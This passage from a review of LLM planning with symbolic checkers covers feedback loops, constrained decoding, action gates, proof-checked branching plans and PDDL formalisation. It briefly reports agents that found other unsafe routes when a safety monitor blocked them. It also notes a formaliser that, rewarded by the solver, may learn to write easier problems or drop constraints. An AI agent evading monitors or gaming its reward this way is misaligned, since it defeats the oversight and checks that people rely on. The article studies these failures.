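Scores rose, but the loop helped little where the model rarely came close to a solution. On the 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o went from 0 correct plans to 6, and GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0. The loop also guarantees only what the critics check. The critic for meeting friends tests only whether each meeting is possible, so it would accept a schedule that wastes half the day.

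These figures don't show that the content of the feedback helped, because they compare one attempt with up to ten. A fair control would be repeated sampling with ten attempts and the same critics. The models also ran at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the prompt had to change to get a different plan.

Further experiments with GPT-4o-mini on the calendar task gave mixed results. Telling the model only that its plan was wrong worked consistently worse than giving it full feedback, though reporting just the first error worked about as well as reporting all of them. But when the prompt included earlier failed plans, adding the critiques of those plans made no significant difference. Asking for several solutions in each round, which mainly gives the model more guesses, raised the score from 61.6% to 87.4%.

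On the travel task, Gundawar and colleagues deleted rooms from the data once a critic had ruled them out. This raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1% but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's.

### Repairing the rules instead of the plan

The dispute over feedback is about whether a detailed message works better than a bare rejection within a loop, and whether the whole loop works better than fresh attempts using the same compute. The first may be true even if the second is not. With GPT-4, neither detailed feedback nor the loop had a reliable advantage. Stechly and colleagues found that the model often did as well when it was given the original prompt again, and Valmeekam and colleagues saw no pronounced difference between bare and detailed feedback.

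The strongest evidence for detailed messages comes from a different task, in which a language model writes the domain model itself. In *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*, Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present EgRAT, a system that gives the language model a description in ordinary language and a list of names for the facts and actions. The language model must then work out every precondition and effect.

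EgRAT tests the resulting domain model on 20 tasks, 10 that should be solvable and 10 that should not. Both kinds are necessary because a model in which no action is possible would correctly reject all the unsolvable tasks, while one with no preconditions would allow actions that should be impossible.

For each task, EgRAT translates the domain model, the starting state and the goal into a formula for a SAT solver. The formula has a true-or-false variable for every action and every fact at each step, up to a fixed limit. For example, one variable represents "the plan takes stack(a, b) at step 2" and another represents "ontable(a) is true before step 2". The constraints require that an action's preconditions hold when the plan takes it, that its effects follow, and that nothing else changes. Values that satisfy the whole formula describe a plan. If no values do, no plan exists within the step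 limit.

Suppose blocks a and b are on the table, the goal is on(a, b), and the test expects the plan pick-up(a), stack(a, b). The model has written a spurious precondition: stack(x, y) requires ontable(x). The formula now contains a contradiction:

```
pick-up(a) at step 1   makes     ontable(a) false before step 2
stack(a, b) at step 2  requires  ontable(a) true  before step 2
```

The solver finds no solution, so the domain model fails a task it should pass. EgRAT then computes a minimal unsatisfiable subset, an unsatisfiable core that becomes satisfiable if any one constraint is removed. It assumes the starting state and goal are correct and looks for the fault among the rules that came from the model.

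Here the subset contains two rules: picking up a block makes ontable false, and stacking a block requires ontable. The next prompt describes the task, lists both rules and asks for a revision because at least one is wrong. The solver can't determine which, since removing either would make the plan pass. The language model has to use the knowledge that lifting a block takes it off the table to infer that the mistake is in stack.

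If the domain model allows a plan for an unsolvable task, EgRAT lists the rules that make the plan work. For example, the language model might write that unstack requires a block not to be clear, when the block should be clear. The solver then finds a plan that picks up a block that shouldn't be movable, and the feedback includes the reversed precondition and the effect that achieves the goal.

Vasileiou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 in six domains, two of which they invented. They damaged the descriptions by randomly removing, adding or reversing 40%, 60% or 80% of the preconditions and effects, which gave 18 settings. They ran each setting five times, with up to ten rounds of revision per run. A second version of the loop reported only which task had failed.

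With the explanations, 15 of the 18 settings reached a domain model that passed all 20 tasks, versus 3 with bare failure notices. In 12 settings, the best domain model from the bare notices passed none of the solvable tasks but still scored 9 or 10 out of 20 by rejecting nearly everything.

All three failures with explanations came in Mystery, the obfuscated version of Blocksworld, where the best scores were 16, 13 and 12. In ordinary Blocksworld, the loop reached 20 at every level of damage. Vasileiou and colleagues suspect that the strange names kept GPT-5.2 from using what it knows about blocks. The example above is consistent with this, since common sense doesn't help decide which of two clashing rules is wrong when they are about "harmony" and "feast". If so, some of the successes may owe as much to familiarity with the domain as to the feedback. Even the two invented domains, an ant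 on a grid and windows that lock, have meaningful names.

The method also depends on someone knowing in advance which tasks are solvable, which requires some knowledge of the correct rules. The same 20 tasks provide both the feedback and the score, so a domain model that passes them all could still be wrong about a task outside the set. The experiment compared explanations only with notices without explanations, and did not include fresh attempts from the original description.

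### Newer tests on plans

In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) correct plans with a loop that combines VAL and a goal recogniser, a program that infers the likely goal of a sequence of actions. If the inferred goal differs from the user's, the next prompt includes a description of the mismatch. The model has up to five rounds to refine its plan.

| Percentage solved | Blocksworld, direct | Blocksworld, feedback | Obfuscated, direct | Obfuscated, feedback |
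|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 43.3 | 65.5 |

Feedback helped with plans of 2 to 14 actions, but all the models did poorly at 14 and 16. Doubling the output limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens substantially improved the results with feedback but hardly changed the results without it. These plans are still much shorter than the thousand-step plans the strongest models now attempt.

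When the revision loop stopped at the first valid plan, 71.3% of tasks ended with a valid plan. Continuing until the plan was also the shortest possible lowered this to 63.2%, because some revisions broke plans that already worked.

Like the 2024 tests, this experiment doesn't control for the extra attempts. If DeepSeek-R1 had a 43.3% chance of solving each obfuscated task, five independent guesses per task would solve 94% of them. That is an overestimate, as it was for GPT-4, but extra guesses alone might still account for a rise to 65.5%. The starting scores are also unstable. GPT-4o's direct score in Blocksworld is 35.5% in the main results and 53.3% in a later comparison that gives the model only the PDDL files.

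Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, did include a control. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld tasks, with 180 seconds for each. In one version, the model wrote whole plans and started over whenever a validator rejected one. In the other, it took one action at a time in a simulator, saw the new state after each action and could go back to the start.

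The model solved 68 tasks with step-by-step feedback and 65 with blind retries. With one run per task, that difference could easily be due to chance. Each solution took 5.7 times as many tokens with the feedback. A classical planner solved 87 tasks.

Göbel and colleagues blame the kind of feedback. The simulator confirms that an action was possible and shows the resulting state, but the model has to judge whether it is getting closer to the goal. It sometimes judged badly, and in six tasks it gave up because it concluded that no solution existed. Blind retries solved four of those six.

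### Using the verdicts to guide a search

A checker can also influence later attempts without sending the model a message. In *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier*, Shao, You and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose steps and a symbolic verifier to discard illegal ones. The search scores partial solutions and keeps only the most promising. The planner learns to score them from the verifier's verdicts on finished attempts, whereas the earlier Tree of Thoughts method asks the language model for the scores.

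In Game of 24, suppose an attempt has the numbers 4 and 6 left and then multiplies them to reach 24. The verifier confirms success, and the planner passes that result back to every state on the path. For a state *s* and a goal condition *p*, the update is

*v*(*s*, *p*) ← max(*v*(*s*, *p*), verdict on *p* at the end of the path)

A state's value is therefore the best result any path through it has achieved. When a task has several conditions, the state has a value for each, and its overall score is the lowest of them, so doing well on one condition can't make up for breaking another.

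The planner trained on 100 problems for each number game. The tests also replaced the target of 24 with 28 and 30, which are much rarer online.

| Percentage solved, best candidate | Tree of Thoughts: 24 | 28 | 30 | Verifier's verdicts: 24 | 28 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 44 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 0 | 26 | 56 | 49 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 47 | 67 | 77 | 43 | 56 |
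| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 36 | 66 | 93 | 56 | 70 |

The verdicts helped three of the models, but GPT-4o did better with its own judgement in all three games. The gains were larger in a packing puzzle that asks for the highest-scoring set of ten blocks in certain colours. DeepSeek-V3 found the best answer to that puzzle 72% of the time, up from 8%. In travel planning, GPT-4o-mini improved from 11.1% to 22.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 11.1% to 15.6%. In the number games, the new planner had 100 training problems that Tree of Thoughts didn't use, so part of its advantage there may come from training.

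### What could explain the conflicting results?

The value of feedback may depend on what the model is repairing. A prompt that contains the domain model and the task already has all the information that VAL uses, so an error message only saves the model some work. GPT-4 also had a reasonable chance of solving an ordinary Blocksworld task on a fresh try. In EgRAT, every fresh attempt would start from the same damaged description, and the test results provide evidence that the description lacks. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments gave the same model both kinds of repair.

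*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote lists of rules for steering a robot around a grid where moves sometimes slip sideways. A model checker calculated the probability that the robot would reach its goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle. The feedback described the situations where runs most often went wrong, which rule applied and how risky each move was, without revealing the best move. In one case, it showed that the only step a rule allowed carried a 15% risk of collision, and Claude changed the rule to exclude risky moves.

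On 42 random grids, rules written with feedback met every requirement 91.3% of the time, compared with 77.0% for independent restarts. Both methods used about 56 model calls per training set. On maps with a regular pattern the scores were 89.4% and 75.0%, but they varied widely, and Arya and colleagues report a significant lead only for the random grids. The two methods tied at 100% on a Mars rover task and at 0% on long games of Pac-Man. This is good evidence that feedback can beat fresh attempts with equal calls. But these tests differ from the GPT-4 tests in both what is repaired and the randomness of the environment, so they don't show which difference matters.

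Another possibility is that some messages are more useful than others. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) varied the messages' content directly, using 50 short text adventures with a limit of four calls per game.

| Percentage of games won | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28 | 16 |
| Location and rejected command | 36 | 18 |
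| Location, rejected command and allowed commands, in prose | 70 | 58 |
| The same content as a labelled record | 72 | 58 |

Pointing to the error added little, and nearly all the gain came from listing up to 12 commands that would have worked at that point. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open. The list included the command the model needed, which was to take the spork from the chest. When the model got only the original error message, it won no more games with a limit of eight calls than with a limit of four.

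A list of allowed actions may help less in a longer task. In Blocksworld, Claude Haiku 4.5 could also ask the simulator for every possible action, but it barely beat blind retries. The text adventures need only two correct steps, so a list of allowed commands nearly gives the answer. In a Blocksworld plan with dozens of steps, most allowed actions don't help reach the goal. The effect of precision is untested for EgRAT, because every version that pointed to the faulty action also listed the clashing rules.

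Model strength is a third possible explanation, and it has been tested in programming. *AlgoVeri* (2026) asks models to write code along with a proof that it is correct. The strongest models improved steadily over repeated rounds of feedback, but for open models, separate attempts with the same budget worked as well or better. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) also found that error messages helped stronger models more, while weaker ones gained more from the variety of fresh samples. However, it used temperature 0 for repairs and 0.8 for fresh samples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of error messages from that of temperature. Model strength also can't fully explain when feedback helps, since Ray and Goyal got large gains with two small models.

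Feedback can also hurt by keeping a model close to its first mistake. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), which studies theorem proving, describes a test by Verma (2026) in which small code models stayed anchored to the failed code in their prompts. In that test, giving the models error details had no clear advantage over telling them only that the code had failed. Two studies by Iscan (2026) used placebo feedback, which has the right form but no useful content. One found that real content helped within a repair loop, but it did not show that repair beat fresh attempts. The other found no confirmed benefit.

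Budgets complicate all these comparisons, because runs with the same number of calls can use very different numbers of tokens. In the Blocksworld simulator, the version with feedback used nearly six times as many tokens per run as the version without, given equal time. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than fresh sampling, partly because a loop can stop as soon as the code passes. Vasileiou and colleagues matched the maximum number of rounds, and Arya and colleagues the maximum number of calls, but neither matched tokens. For planning, the missing experiment would compare fresh attempts, bare rejections and full explanations on both plans and domain models, using one current model and the same number of tokens for each.

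## How can a checker act while the plan is being written?

In most of the loops described so far, the model finishes a plan before the checker checks it, so a mistake at step 2 can make everything written after it useless. A checker can also act earlier. It can limit the next word or action, track the state during a search, or prove that every branch of a plan obeys the rules before an agent takes the first step.

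### Removing tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program then picks one. Constrained decoding puts a checker between those two operations. The checker removes each token that no legal continuation could follow, then rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. If *h* is the text so far and *v* is a candidate token, the new probability is

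*q*(*v* | *h*) = *p*(*v* | *h*) · *m*(*hv*) / Σ_*w* *p*(*w* | *h*) · *m*(*hw*)

where *p* is the model's own probability, the sum runs over all tokens *w*, and *m* is 1 if the extended text still has a legal completion and 0 if it doesn't.

Checking a plan as it is written differs from sampling whole plans and keeping the valid ones. Suppose blocks a and b are on the table, the user wants a tower with either block on top, and the plan has two steps chosen from pick-up and stack. For simplicity, each action is one token. The model starts with pick-up(a) 60% of the time, but usually follows it with pick-up(b), which is illegal because the hand is full. When it starts with pick-up(b), it usually finishes correctly.

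| First step | Model's probability | Chance that the second step is legal | Probability of a valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(a) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| pick-up(b) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

If a program samples whole plans and discards the failures, b is on top in 0.36 / 0.42 = 86% of the remaining plans. With masking, both first steps are legal, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The mask then forces the only legal second step, so a is on top in 60% of the plans. Both methods produce only valid plans, but masking reverses which plan is more likely.

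The mask ignores how likely the model is to finish well from each point. To match whole-plan sampling, each token's probability would have to be

*p*(*v* | *h*, valid) ∝ *p*(*v* | *h*) · P(the model goes on to a valid plan | *hv*)

The last factor usually takes too much computation to calculate, because it covers every possible continuation. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates it with a much simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model. The method also develops several partial outputs in parallel and reweights them as they grow, which brings the results closer to whole-output sampling.

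### Grammar is easy to enforce, but the goal is not

Given a grammar, a program can determine whether a partial text has a legal completion. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, its checker allows exactly the prefixes that can be completed.

Even if the checker allows only legal tokens, the output may not end in time. Dang and colleagues point out that a model can keep writing opening braces, each of them legal, until it runs out of tokens. They work backwards from the finished outputs and allow a token only if the text can still end within the token limit. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for richer grammars by estimating how far each partial output is from a legal ending.

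Plans are harder to check because an action can be possible and still put the goal out of reach. A checker can look up whether an action is possible, but checking whether the goal is still reachable afterwards means solving the rest of the planning problem. In Sokoban, for example, pushing a box into a corner can be legal, but the box can never be moved out again. If the box belongs somewhere else, the plan has reached a dead end, even though a mask that tests only preconditions would have allowed every step.

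A solver can prevent dead ends when the number of choices is limited. *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Previti, Vandikas and colleagues, 2026) uses one to configure products. Before each choice, an SMT solver works out which values still allow a complete solution, and the model can pick only from those. In the paper's laptop example, an i7 processor needs at least 16 GB of memory, and that much memory needs an extended battery. Once the model picks the i7, the solver removes the 8 GB option, and once the model picks 16 GB, only the extended battery is left.

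The result always satisfies the formal rules, but it may not be what the user wanted. For example, the early choice of an i7 rules out a standard battery, even if the user asked for one. A second version therefore prompts the model before each choice to judge whether any remaining option suits the request. If the answer is no, the system goes back and changes earlier choices. The result still satisfies the rules, but whether it matches the request depends on the model's judgement.

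The same method would work for plans up to a fixed length, because a SAT or SMT formula can express whether any valid plan starts with the steps chosen so far. But a solver that finds such a plan has already solved the task. The model then just chooses among valid plans, which is useful only if its choices reflect user preferences that the formal goal leaves out.

Solvers also sometimes fail to reach an answer. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026), which constrains code as a model writes it, offers two ways to handle this. The system can reject the unverified token, which is safe but may exclude a good program, or it can continue and rely on a later check.

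*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies constrained decoding to household robot plans and includes the goal in the constraint. A single automaton (a table of states and allowed transitions) that tracked both the spelling of the output and the state of the house would have 350 million states for a typical task and need 107 TB of memory. *Meta-Ctrl* instead uses one automaton to check the grammar token by token and another to track preconditions and the goal, treating each complete action as a single symbol. Together they have 57,000 states and need 1.6 GB, which is small enough to calculate which states can still lead to the goal within 40 actions.

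The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on 342 tasks in the VirtualHome simulator.

| Constraint on the model | Plans that ran to the end (%) | Plans that reached the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Grammar only | 97.3 | 1.4 |
| Grammar, preconditions and goal, with a yes-or-no mask | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| The same rules, weighted by likely futures | 97.7 | 90.4 |
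| The same rules, searched without a language model | 93.1 | 83.8 |

With the grammar mask, nearly every plan was executable but useless, because the model tended towards the shortest well-formed output. Once the rules included the goal, weighting each action by what was likely to follow it scored about nine points higher than a plain mask, so the bias in the two-block example can matter in practice. But the rules accounted for most of the performance, since a search that used them without any language model beat the masked model and came within seven points of the best result.

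A plan can satisfy all the encoded rules and still fail, because the rules may be incomplete. The VirtualHome prompts supplied 82% of the preconditions. In BEHAVIOR, another simulator, they supplied only 24%, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues filled the gap with a public list of object types and some general rules. These were too strict and excluded 17% of the reference plans. When the rules make a task look impossible, the system goes back to checking only grammar, and its guarantee about preconditions and goals no longer applies.

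### Blocking an action and repairing one sub-goal

Constrained decoding needs access to the model's token probabilities. In a simpler design, the model writes a few complete actions and a checker tests them before a robot carries them out. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built this way for household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator.

SAGE first asks the language model to split a task into two to five sub-goals, then to write a block of steps for each. A rule-based gate goes through each block. It is about 250 lines of Python, makes no model calls and takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan. It keeps track of where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and which objects are open or switched on. The main rules are:

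- To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand.
- To place an object somewhere, it must be holding one and have arrived at that place.
- To open, close or switch something on or off, it must have found that object.
- To put something in a container, the container must be open.

The gate stops at the first violation and returns a reason from a fixed list, such as picking up an object before finding it. The model then revises the block with that reason in the prompt.

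If a step fails during execution, SAGE replays the completed steps through the rules to compute the current state. It then prompts the model to rewrite only the remaining steps of the failed sub-goal. A repair takes at most two model calls.

A plan written with the gate can still break the rules, because the published procedure limits the number of revisions, doesn't recheck the last one, and doesn't recheck later sub-goals after a repair. On longer tasks, 93% to 95% of SAGE's steps satisfied their preconditions. The gate has to run again just before each action to block the rest.

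Bui and colleagues tested SAGE on 75 tasks with small open models. Their main score, completeness, is the share of the relevant objects that a plan uses, so it doesn't measure whether the plan reaches the goal. SAGE tied with the strongest alternatives and was slightly behind Hierarchical Few-Shot, which also splits tasks into sub-goals but has no gate. With Qwen2.5 7B, for example, SAGE scored 0.870 and Hierarchical Few-Shot scored 0.878. There was little room for improvement, because every strong method had a perfect score in 52% of cases.

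They therefore joined two or three tasks from the same scene to make 74 compound tasks, where the differences were larger.

| Completeness on compound tasks | Single prompt | Hierarchical Few-Shot | SAGE | SAGE's lead over Hierarchical Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.854 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.757 | 0.783 | 0.902 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.629 | 0.499 | 0.728 | 0.229 |
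| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.570 | 0.824 | 0.880 | 0.057 |

SAGE's reported lead of 0.06 to 0.23 somewhat overstates its advantage. With Llama 3.2, Hierarchical Few-Shot did worse than a single prompt, which SAGE beat by only 0.10. SAGE's lead over the better of the two alternatives for each model is 0.06 to 0.12.

The evidence that SAGE repairs plans with fewer model calls is stronger. When the experimenters made one step fail in each task, every method recovered every time, but SAGE needed 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls than methods that rewrote the whole plan. On the single tasks, it averaged 1.18 calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for the others. This reduction applies only to repairs; over a whole task, SAGE uses about seven times as many tokens as a single prompt.

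The gate's effect on other planners depended on how many mistakes they made. For plans from a single prompt, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 0.107, while the gains for more structured planners were too small to be statistically reliable. In a separate test on 305 VirtualHome tasks, the gate removed redundant steps and helped the smaller models write executable plans, but it did not change how often plans were correct.

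Blocking actions one at a time can also leave an agent stuck. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of customer-service agents' unsafe actions. But in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The review rates this evidence, which comes from a single study, as very uncertain.

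### Searching ahead

An agent can avoid some dead ends by exploring several continuations before it commits to one. Monte Carlo tree search does this by building a tree of possible action sequences. In each round it follows a promising path through the tree, adds a new action, estimates how good the result is, and updates the scores along the path. A common rule is to follow the action with the highest value of

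*v*/*n* + *C*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *v* is the total reward from earlier visits to that action, *n* is the number of those visits, *N* is the number of visits to the state before it, and *C* is a constant. The first term favours actions that have worked well, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried.

To add an action, the search needs the state that the action leads to. If a sound checker calculates that state from the rules, the tree contains only paths that the rules allow. If a language model predicts it instead, the tree may include paths that the rules don't allow.

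*SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, 2025), despite having "symbolic" in its full title, uses a language model to check the plan as it is being written. The same model has three roles. As planner it proposes an action, as simulator it writes a plausible description of the outcome, and as critic it scores the action's strategic value. The search gives equal weight to the critic's score and a simple validity test. SPIRAL therefore does not guarantee that its plans are executable. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a tool call will succeed, SPIRAL has no symbolic transition model to correct the prediction.

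Simulating outcomes can still improve results. In one test, each method took over the tasks that a simpler prompt had failed. With Llama 4 Maverick, SPIRAL brought the total solved to 83.6% on a set of tasks using everyday software tools, compared with 67.4% for the next-best search method. Removing the simulator lowered SPIRAL's accuracy from 93.0% to 55.3% on a second set of tasks, but only from 83.3% to 81.0% on the everyday tools.

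*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a symbolic transition model instead. A vision-language model first explores a simulated home and records what it finds as a PDDL state. A mask then limits the planning model to actions whose preconditions hold, and the PDDL rules determine each new state. The search rewards plans that reach the goal and scores the others by their estimated distance from it. Every version in the table below used Qwen3.5-27B as the model and started from the same recorded states.

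| Percentage of tasks solved | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No mask and no search | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| Mask only | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| Search only | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| Mask and search | 99.0 | 95.5 |

In VirtualHome, where no successful plan had more than eight actions, adding either the mask or the search was enough. In ALFWorld, where plans can take up to 30 actions, the model needed both, the mask to keep each step legal and the search to steer the plan towards the goal. Most of the remaining failures came from the exploration stage, when the vision-language model missed an object or recorded it in the wrong place. The PDDL rules can't correct these errors, because they are applied to the recorded state as if it were true.

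This comparison did not include a classical planner, although one could have used the same state, rules and goal. It therefore shows that symbolic search helps a language model, but not that the search needed the model. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested a classical planner on their VirtualHome tasks, and it reached the goal in only 47.2% of them. They attribute this to differences between the planner's formal description and the environment that scored the plans.

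### Proving a branching plan

The plans so far have been fixed sequences, but an agent that deals with customers has to react to what it learns. A plan to cancel a flight reservation, for example, may depend on when the customer booked it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write such a plan as steps with conditional branches, then proves properties of every branch before the agent calls any tool.

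Their example involves a policy that a reservation can be cancelled only if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and hasn't yet flown any part of it. The model proposes this plan, shown here in simplified form:

```
LOOKUP       resv = Get-Resv(rid)
CHECK_AGE    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.created, now)
CHECK_RULES  if hrs <= 24: go to DO_CANCEL
             otherwise:    go to NOT_PERMITTED
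DO_CANCEL    Cancel-Resv(rid), then stop
```

The tools' results aren't known in advance, so Soteria carries a symbolic state along each branch, which is a formula describing all the values the plan's variables could have at that point. After LOOKUP, the formula contains the lookup tool's guarantees about its result. CHECK_AGE adds the time tool's guarantees about hrs. The formula then gains hrs ≤ 24 on the branch to DO_CANCEL and hrs > 24 on the branch to NOT_PERMITTED. Where branches meet again, Soteria joins their formulas with "or".

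Writing Σ for the symbolic state at a step, Soteria generates three kinds of condition:

- For each tool call, Σ and the branch condition must together imply the tool's precondition.
- At each step before the end, some set of values must satisfy Σ, or the step could never happen. Σ must also imply that at least one outgoing branch is open, or the plan could get stuck.
- At each end point, the record of calls along the way must satisfy every policy rule. This record exists only inside the proof, and lists the order, inputs and result of each relevant call.

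Soteria passes these conditions to Dafny, an automated program verifier, which tries to prove each one. The cancellation plan can't get stuck at CHECK_RULES, because hrs is either at most 24 or more than 24. But the policy allows a call to Cancel-Resv only after a call to No-Flown has returned "true" for the same reservation. The branch through DO_CANCEL has no such call, so the proof fails. Soteria reports the broken rule to the model, which has up to eight retries to repair the plan.

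A proof of the whole plan can cover duties that arise later, which a gate on single actions can't enforce. In one benchmark, an agent that writes a file must then read it back. A gate can block a bad write, but it can't ensure the later read. Soteria checks that every successful branch of the plan includes the read. The proof doesn't show that the plan is helpful, since a plan that refused every cancellation would also satisfy the rule about flown flights.

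The proof assumes that the tools behave as their formal descriptions specify, and Soteria accepts only plans without loops. In the standard mode, the agent may depart from its plan, and a separate monitor checks each call against the rules just before it happens. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan.

He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks. "Success" here means the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

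| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success (%) | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success (%) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44 | 13 | 32 | 27 |
| With proof | 46 | 10 | 32 | 24 |
| With reusable sub-plans | 50 | 12 | 38 | 22 |
| With the monitor | 60 | 0 | 62 | 0 |

The proof alone did little to prevent violations, because the agent could ignore the plan. Adding the monitor eliminated all the remaining violations, but this is true almost by definition. The monitor enforces the same rules that the experiment used to count violations, and the team corrected and added some rules while auditing the results. Reusable sub-plans, which Soteria verifies once and then treats as single tools, mainly made proofs easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

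The full system had the highest success rate for every model on all three benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, while the best alternative completed 56%. On a benchmark of long file and document tasks, the rules lowered the overall completion rate. Without safeguards, Opus completed 30.2% of those tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without violations.

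The experiment didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan, so it can't show how much the proof adds once a monitor is in place. The closest comparisons are with other runtime monitors, which had much lower success rates, but those systems used their own forms of rules and gave the agent no plan to follow.

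## What happens when the model also writes the formal problem?

A checker needs a formal problem, and in most of the experiments so far a person had already written one. Someone who wants a plan usually has only a request in ordinary language. A language model can act as a formaliser, translating the request into PDDL for a planner or constraints for a solver, which then searches for the plan.

LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, established the basic method. A person supplies the domain model. The language model reads the request and a worked example, then writes the task file with the objects, starting state and goal. A classical planner solves the task, and the language model puts the plan into words. *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (Saraiva and Kirste, 2026) reports that LLM+P with GPT-4 produced valid plans for 90% of Blocksworld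 tasks, 95% of Grippers tasks (a robot carrying balls between rooms) and 85% of Storage tasks.

### Parse, solve, diagnose, edit

LLM+P translated each request once. Most current systems add a repair loop with four stages:

1. Parse. A validator tests whether the file is well formed, whether it declares every object it mentions, and whether each predicate has the right number and type of arguments.
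2. Solve. A planner searches for a plan within a time limit.
3. Diagnose. If either stage fails, a program turns the error log into a message about a particular part of the file.
4. Edit. The language model changes that part, keeps the rest, and the loop starts again.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* gives an example from Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. The model declares the package, the truck, the starting point and the destination, but leaves out the fact that two of the locations are connected. The file parses, but the planner finds no plan because the truck can't move. The diagnosis identifies the missing connection, and adding one fact fixes the task.

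How much the loop helps depends on how good the first translation is. In the same paper, a small Llama model wrote files, 76.3% of which parsed, but the planner could solve only 9.7% of those. After the model was trained on correct examples, the planner could solve 80.1% of the files that parsed. Up to five rounds of repair raised that to just 80.7%.

### A constraint lost in translation

A file counts as a success in these scores if the planner can solve it. But a plan is valid only for the problem as written, and a mistranslated problem may be easier to solve than the real one.

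Suppose blocks a and b are on the table and block c is on top of a. The user asks for a on top of b and adds that c has wet paint, so it must not go on the table. Two more Blocksworld actions matter here: unstack(x, y) lifts x off y, and put-down(x) places the held block on the table. To express the ban, put-down(x) gets an extra precondition, table-ok(x), and a faithful task file lists that fact only for a and b:

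```
start: ontable(a), ontable(b), on(c, a), clear(b), clear(c), handempty,
       table-ok(a), table-ok(b)
goal:  on(a, b)
```

This task has no solution. The hand can't pick up a until it has taken c off a and put c down. Since the table is forbidden, c must go on b, which leaves no room there for a.

Now suppose the model overlooks the remark about the paint and lists table-ok for all three blocks. The planner quickly finds a plan:

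```
unstack(c, a), put-down(c), pick-up(a), stack(a, b)
```

The file parses, the goal is right, and VAL accepts the plan that puts the wet block on the table. Dropping a goal has a similar effect, because every plan that achieves the full list of goals also achieves the shorter one.

A repair loop can introduce this mistake. If the first translation is faithful, the planner finds no plan. The loop treats that as an error, and the easiest edit that makes the task solvable is to add table-ok(c). In the Logistics example, however, adding a fact after a failed search was the right repair. The planner finds no plan in either case, so only the user's request shows which edit is correct.

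Most errors seem to leave the file solvable. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, tested a loop that repaired only files that failed to run. On PDDL tasks, the loop did no better than the first translation, because nearly all the incorrect files ran without an error.

### Training a formaliser on the solver's verdicts

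A model rewarded only when its problem is solved may learn to write easy problems. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, tried to prevent this without human-written PDDL. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three roles. As actor, it writes the domain model and the task file. As judge, it predicts how likely the planner is to solve them. As editor, it uses the planner's error messages to repair a failed attempt, up to five times.

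The actor's reward is *b*₀ + 0.3*s*, where *b*₀ is 1 if the planner solves the first attempt and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the judge's score between 0 and 1. The editor's reward is *b*_T − 0.1*T*, where *b*_T is the final result and *T* is the number of edits. The judge learns from the planner's results, with an extra penalty for confidently approving a file that fails.

To measure faithfulness, Zhang and colleagues compared each solved problem with a reference problem that the model never saw in training. An automatic checker tested three things:

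- The goal had to be equivalent to the reference goal, ignoring differences in names.
- The objects and their types had to match.
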